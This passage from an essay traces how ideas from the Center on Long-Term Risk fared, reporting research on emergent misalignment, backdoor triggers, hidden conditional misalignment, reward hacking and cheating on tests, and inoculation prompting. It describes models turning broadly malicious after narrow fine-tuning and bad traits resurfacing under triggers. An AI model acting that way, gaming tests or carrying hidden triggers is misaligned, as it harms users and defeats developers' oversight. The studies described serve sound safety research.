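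Several people are links between this work and CLR. Julian Stastny, who co-wrote the post on early schemers, used to be a researcher there, according to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Finnveden was at Redwood when he discussed the subject in Forethought's *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*. Oesterheld has also moved to Redwood, but he may not have brought his old proposal with him. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld* describes his job there as improving how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, work he does largely with Anthropic.

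The deals also differ in purpose, since they are meant to make an AI takeover less likely, whereas a fail-safe measure makes one less terrible. In 2016, Gloor had touched on bargaining with AIs that have modest goals, but he didn't propose paying them to confess.

### Backup goals, dummy goals and limited tasks

Backup goal functions and dummy goals seem to have disappeared. Neither is in Finnveden's backup plans, where they would fit naturally, in CLR's plans for 2025 and 2026, or in its current agenda for research on language models. CLR had more reason than anyone to keep pursuing these ideas. Their absence from its plans and agenda, together with Gloor's later judgement that most of his 2016 ideas were clumsy, suggests that their supporters abandoned them.

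Testing models for dangerous behaviour before release is now common. The practice fits Baumann's proposal for tripwires, but it has many other origins.

Yudkowsky proposed limited task AI, and Gloor later adopted the idea. Today's language models also carry out tasks for users, but companies train them on human writing, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose goals contained no description of what people dread. In *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025), Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan of CLR describe the helpful assistant as largely a recombination of characters the model absorbed from its training text. Some of those characters are malicious, and experiments earlier in 2025 had shown how easily a model can start acting like one.

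### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley, Tan, Warncke and five others reported that training a language model to do one bad thing can make it malicious in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. In the worst cases, about half the answers were misaligned.

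OpenAI researchers soon extended the result to eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions per area, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o misaligned on a set of 44 test prompts, while training on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. In its private reasoning, o3-mini sometimes took on a "bad boy persona".

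Wang and colleagues also analyzed GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which separates that activity into components people can try to interpret. They picked out ten components, from 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening that component made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

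This is uncomfortable for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's advice to keep AI designs far from the worst outcomes, because the malicious character was already in the model and a fairly simple change brought it out. However, OpenAI's measure of misalignment covered behavior such as recommending a bank robbery, which is far less severe than creating suffering on a cosmic scale.

CLR counts the original study as a collaboration. In May 2024, before Warncke became a fellow at CLR, its fund paid him £3,200 for a project with CLR staff. Mia Taylor of CLR and others then trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Even training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in music and architecture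 made it give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

Further training can hide some misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar models, after training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, behaved well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled their original training, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

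Mixing good data with bad had the same drawback. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts. Adding a coding template to the prompts raised the figure to 22.3%.

### Inoculation prompting

CLR's researchers also worked on a way to prevent this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training data that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that instruction. Six of the seven authors listed CLR as an affiliation.

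In the simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After training without an added instruction, the model answered new questions in Spanish and in capitals. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

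The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that normally make models broadly malicious: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this effect in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behavior they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

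Another test involved a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The training set contained 6,000 insecure programs whose requests included the trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose requests didn't. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger's effect, so developers wouldn't need to know what the trigger was or which examples contained it.

A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme found the same method at about the same time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs that cheated by passing the tests without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the models later cheated much less and still learned to program. The instructions that most reliably produced the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it best afterwards. In some cases the method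 also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The group credited Tan and colleagues with the method's name.

Anthropic now uses the method. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite the company's risk reports, which describe using the method in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup precaution for Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues also write that Anthropic has used it in production training.

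This meets the test's requirement that the idea be in use, but its origins are mixed. Anthropic's researchers cite the CLR-led paper and share its terminology, but they arrived at the method independently. They would probably be using a very similar method if CLR had never existed.

Inoculation also has a weakness that matters for the worst outcomes. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

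CLR researchers and their collaborators responded with a version that mixes in safe examples under a variety of other prompts. David Africa, who had also worked on the original CLR-led paper, and Holmes went further and replaced the English instruction with an invented token that developers remove before release, so that users can't type it. In one experiment on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time in a model trained with the CLR version and 0.1% of the time in one trained with the new token. The new method failed on flattery and harassment. According to Africa and Holmes, the harmful behaviour also remains in the model but is hidden behind an input that users can't reach.

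Yudkowsky would have reason to object to inoculation prompting, which gives a bad trait a name and trains the model to display it under that name. He feared that describing a bad outcome to a system brings the system closer to causing it. The model behaves better as long as the label isn't used, but the trait can be triggered if someone finds the label or the model reacts to something similar. That risk may be acceptable for the small-scale misbehaviour that companies worry about every day. It is harder to justify for a trait such as sadism in a very powerful AI, where a single activation could be disastrous.

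### CLR's reasons for studying character

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does connect this research with s-risks in its own documents. *Model Persona Research Agenda* says the main concern is the deliberate creation of suffering, and names spite, sadism and punitiveness as traits that could lead to it. If AI ends up misaligned, CLR would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious, and that it stayed on Earth rather than spread through space. Gloor's original idea was that some failures are much worse than others, so it is worth influencing which one happens, and CLR applies this to language models.

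The interest in cruelty also predates the experiments. CLR's catalogue includes a 2020 article by David Althaus and Baumann about sadistic and psychopathic dictators. In 2024 the CLR Fund, where Baumann is one of three managers, paid £9,000 for tests of how punitive AI models are.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also had a strategic reason. In its *2025 Plans*, it said that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community. It wanted a line of experiments that outsiders would easily understand and that would create opportunities to work with the companies. Research on character was one of three candidates, along with how AI systems behave in long interactions and how AI might help with strategy research. CLR planned to choose according to how tractable each subject was, how well it suited the team and whether outside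 collaborators were available.

Warncke, Riché and Tan acknowledge that their research may not carry over to the systems that matter most. A superintelligent AI might have a character unlike any human one, or strong optimisation might produce the same traits whatever character the AI started with. They call their approach "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, but they don't know of any experiments much more likely to be useful. A commenter asked how anyone could decide which characters to study, since the training data contains an enormous number of them.

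### Suffering in company and policy documents

These findings entered mainstream research without the s-risk motive. Some of the people behind the work worry about astronomical suffering, but a reader could follow most of it without learning this. Wang and colleagues present emergent misalignment as a problem of predicting how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. Wichers and colleagues were trying to stop cheating and flattery when developers can't supervise training perfectly. Anthropic includes the effects of a model's persona in a list of research directions and says it wants to understand why assistants behave well in unfamiliar situations and how small changes of character might alter that. Even Tan and colleagues introduced inoculation prompting as a way to learn useful behaviour from data without its side effects.

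In its 2025 review, CLR celebrates the follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic but mentions no company safety policy that deals with s-risks, though it would have had good reason to report one if it knew of one.

In 2026 suffering-focused writers were still arguing that AI governance largely overlooks suffering. One paper lists three sources of suffering, which are people who misuse AI, misaligned AI that is out of control, and AI that is out of control but faithful to flawed human values. The last resembles the harm Gloor expected from an AI that disregards minds unlike human ones. The paper recommends that governments and developers assess how AI systems affect suffering and keep those systems under responsible human control. Another proposal would create a field of "suffering-focused AI governance", covering warfare, animal welfare, the treatment of artificial minds and other subjects.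 Its first task would be to check whether existing policies, most of which have other aims, also reduce suffering.

People who campaign on a subject tend to call it neglected, so these complaints aren't independent evidence. But they are consistent with CLR's account, and the writers wouldn't need to propose a new field if governments already had a policy on the problem.

### Baumann's prediction

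Baumann predicted that worst-case AI safety was unlikely to become mainstream, and so far the programme as a whole has not. The few organisations that pursue it under that name are mostly the ones that did so before the prediction.

The spread of inoculation prompting also supports his argument about commercial incentives. A model that cheats on programming tests is a worse product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a remedy, whatever its researchers thought about the far future. No company has shown similar commercial interest in surrogate goals, which would protect against threats that no customer has yet complained about.

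He may have underestimated how much suffering-focused researchers could achieve by working on problems they share with everyone else. Preventing malicious characters probably reduces both s-risks and extinction risk, as Warncke, Riché and Tan argue, and CLR got more attention for that work than for anything on Baumann's original list. The drawback is that the rest of the field can adopt the methods and stop improving them once they are good enough for its own purposes.

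The table shows the result of the test for each idea. "Not yet absorbed" means that people outside CLR have cited or discussed an idea, but nobody is known to use it in a real system.

| Idea | Later appearance | Evidence of descent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on conflict between AI systems | Agendas by Critch and Krueger and by Dafoe and colleagues; the Cooperative AI Foundation | A shared funder, a grant and a joint paper, but the agendas appeared almost together | Arrived at independently, with close links later |
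| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Finnveden's project list; experiments on language models; CLR's draft policies for companies | Direct citation and many of the same researchers | Not yet absorbed |
| Making a misaligned AI fail less badly | Finnveden's backup plans | Use of surrogate goals and of Oesterheld's argument about cooperation | Not yet absorbed |
| Deals with misaligned AIs | Redwood Research | Former CLR staff, but a different purpose | Arrived at independently |
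| Backup goals and dummy goals | None in Finnveden's list or CLR's current plans | None | Dropped |
| Limited task AI | Only a resemblance in today's AI assistants | Yudkowsky's idea, which Gloor took up | Dropped in the form Yudkowsky proposed |
| Emergent misalignment | OpenAI's experiments, which reuse the original test questions | CLR co-authors and direct citation | Absorbed, without the concern about s-risks |
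| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic's training of Claude models | A shared name and citation, but simultaneous discovery | In use, but arrived at independently |
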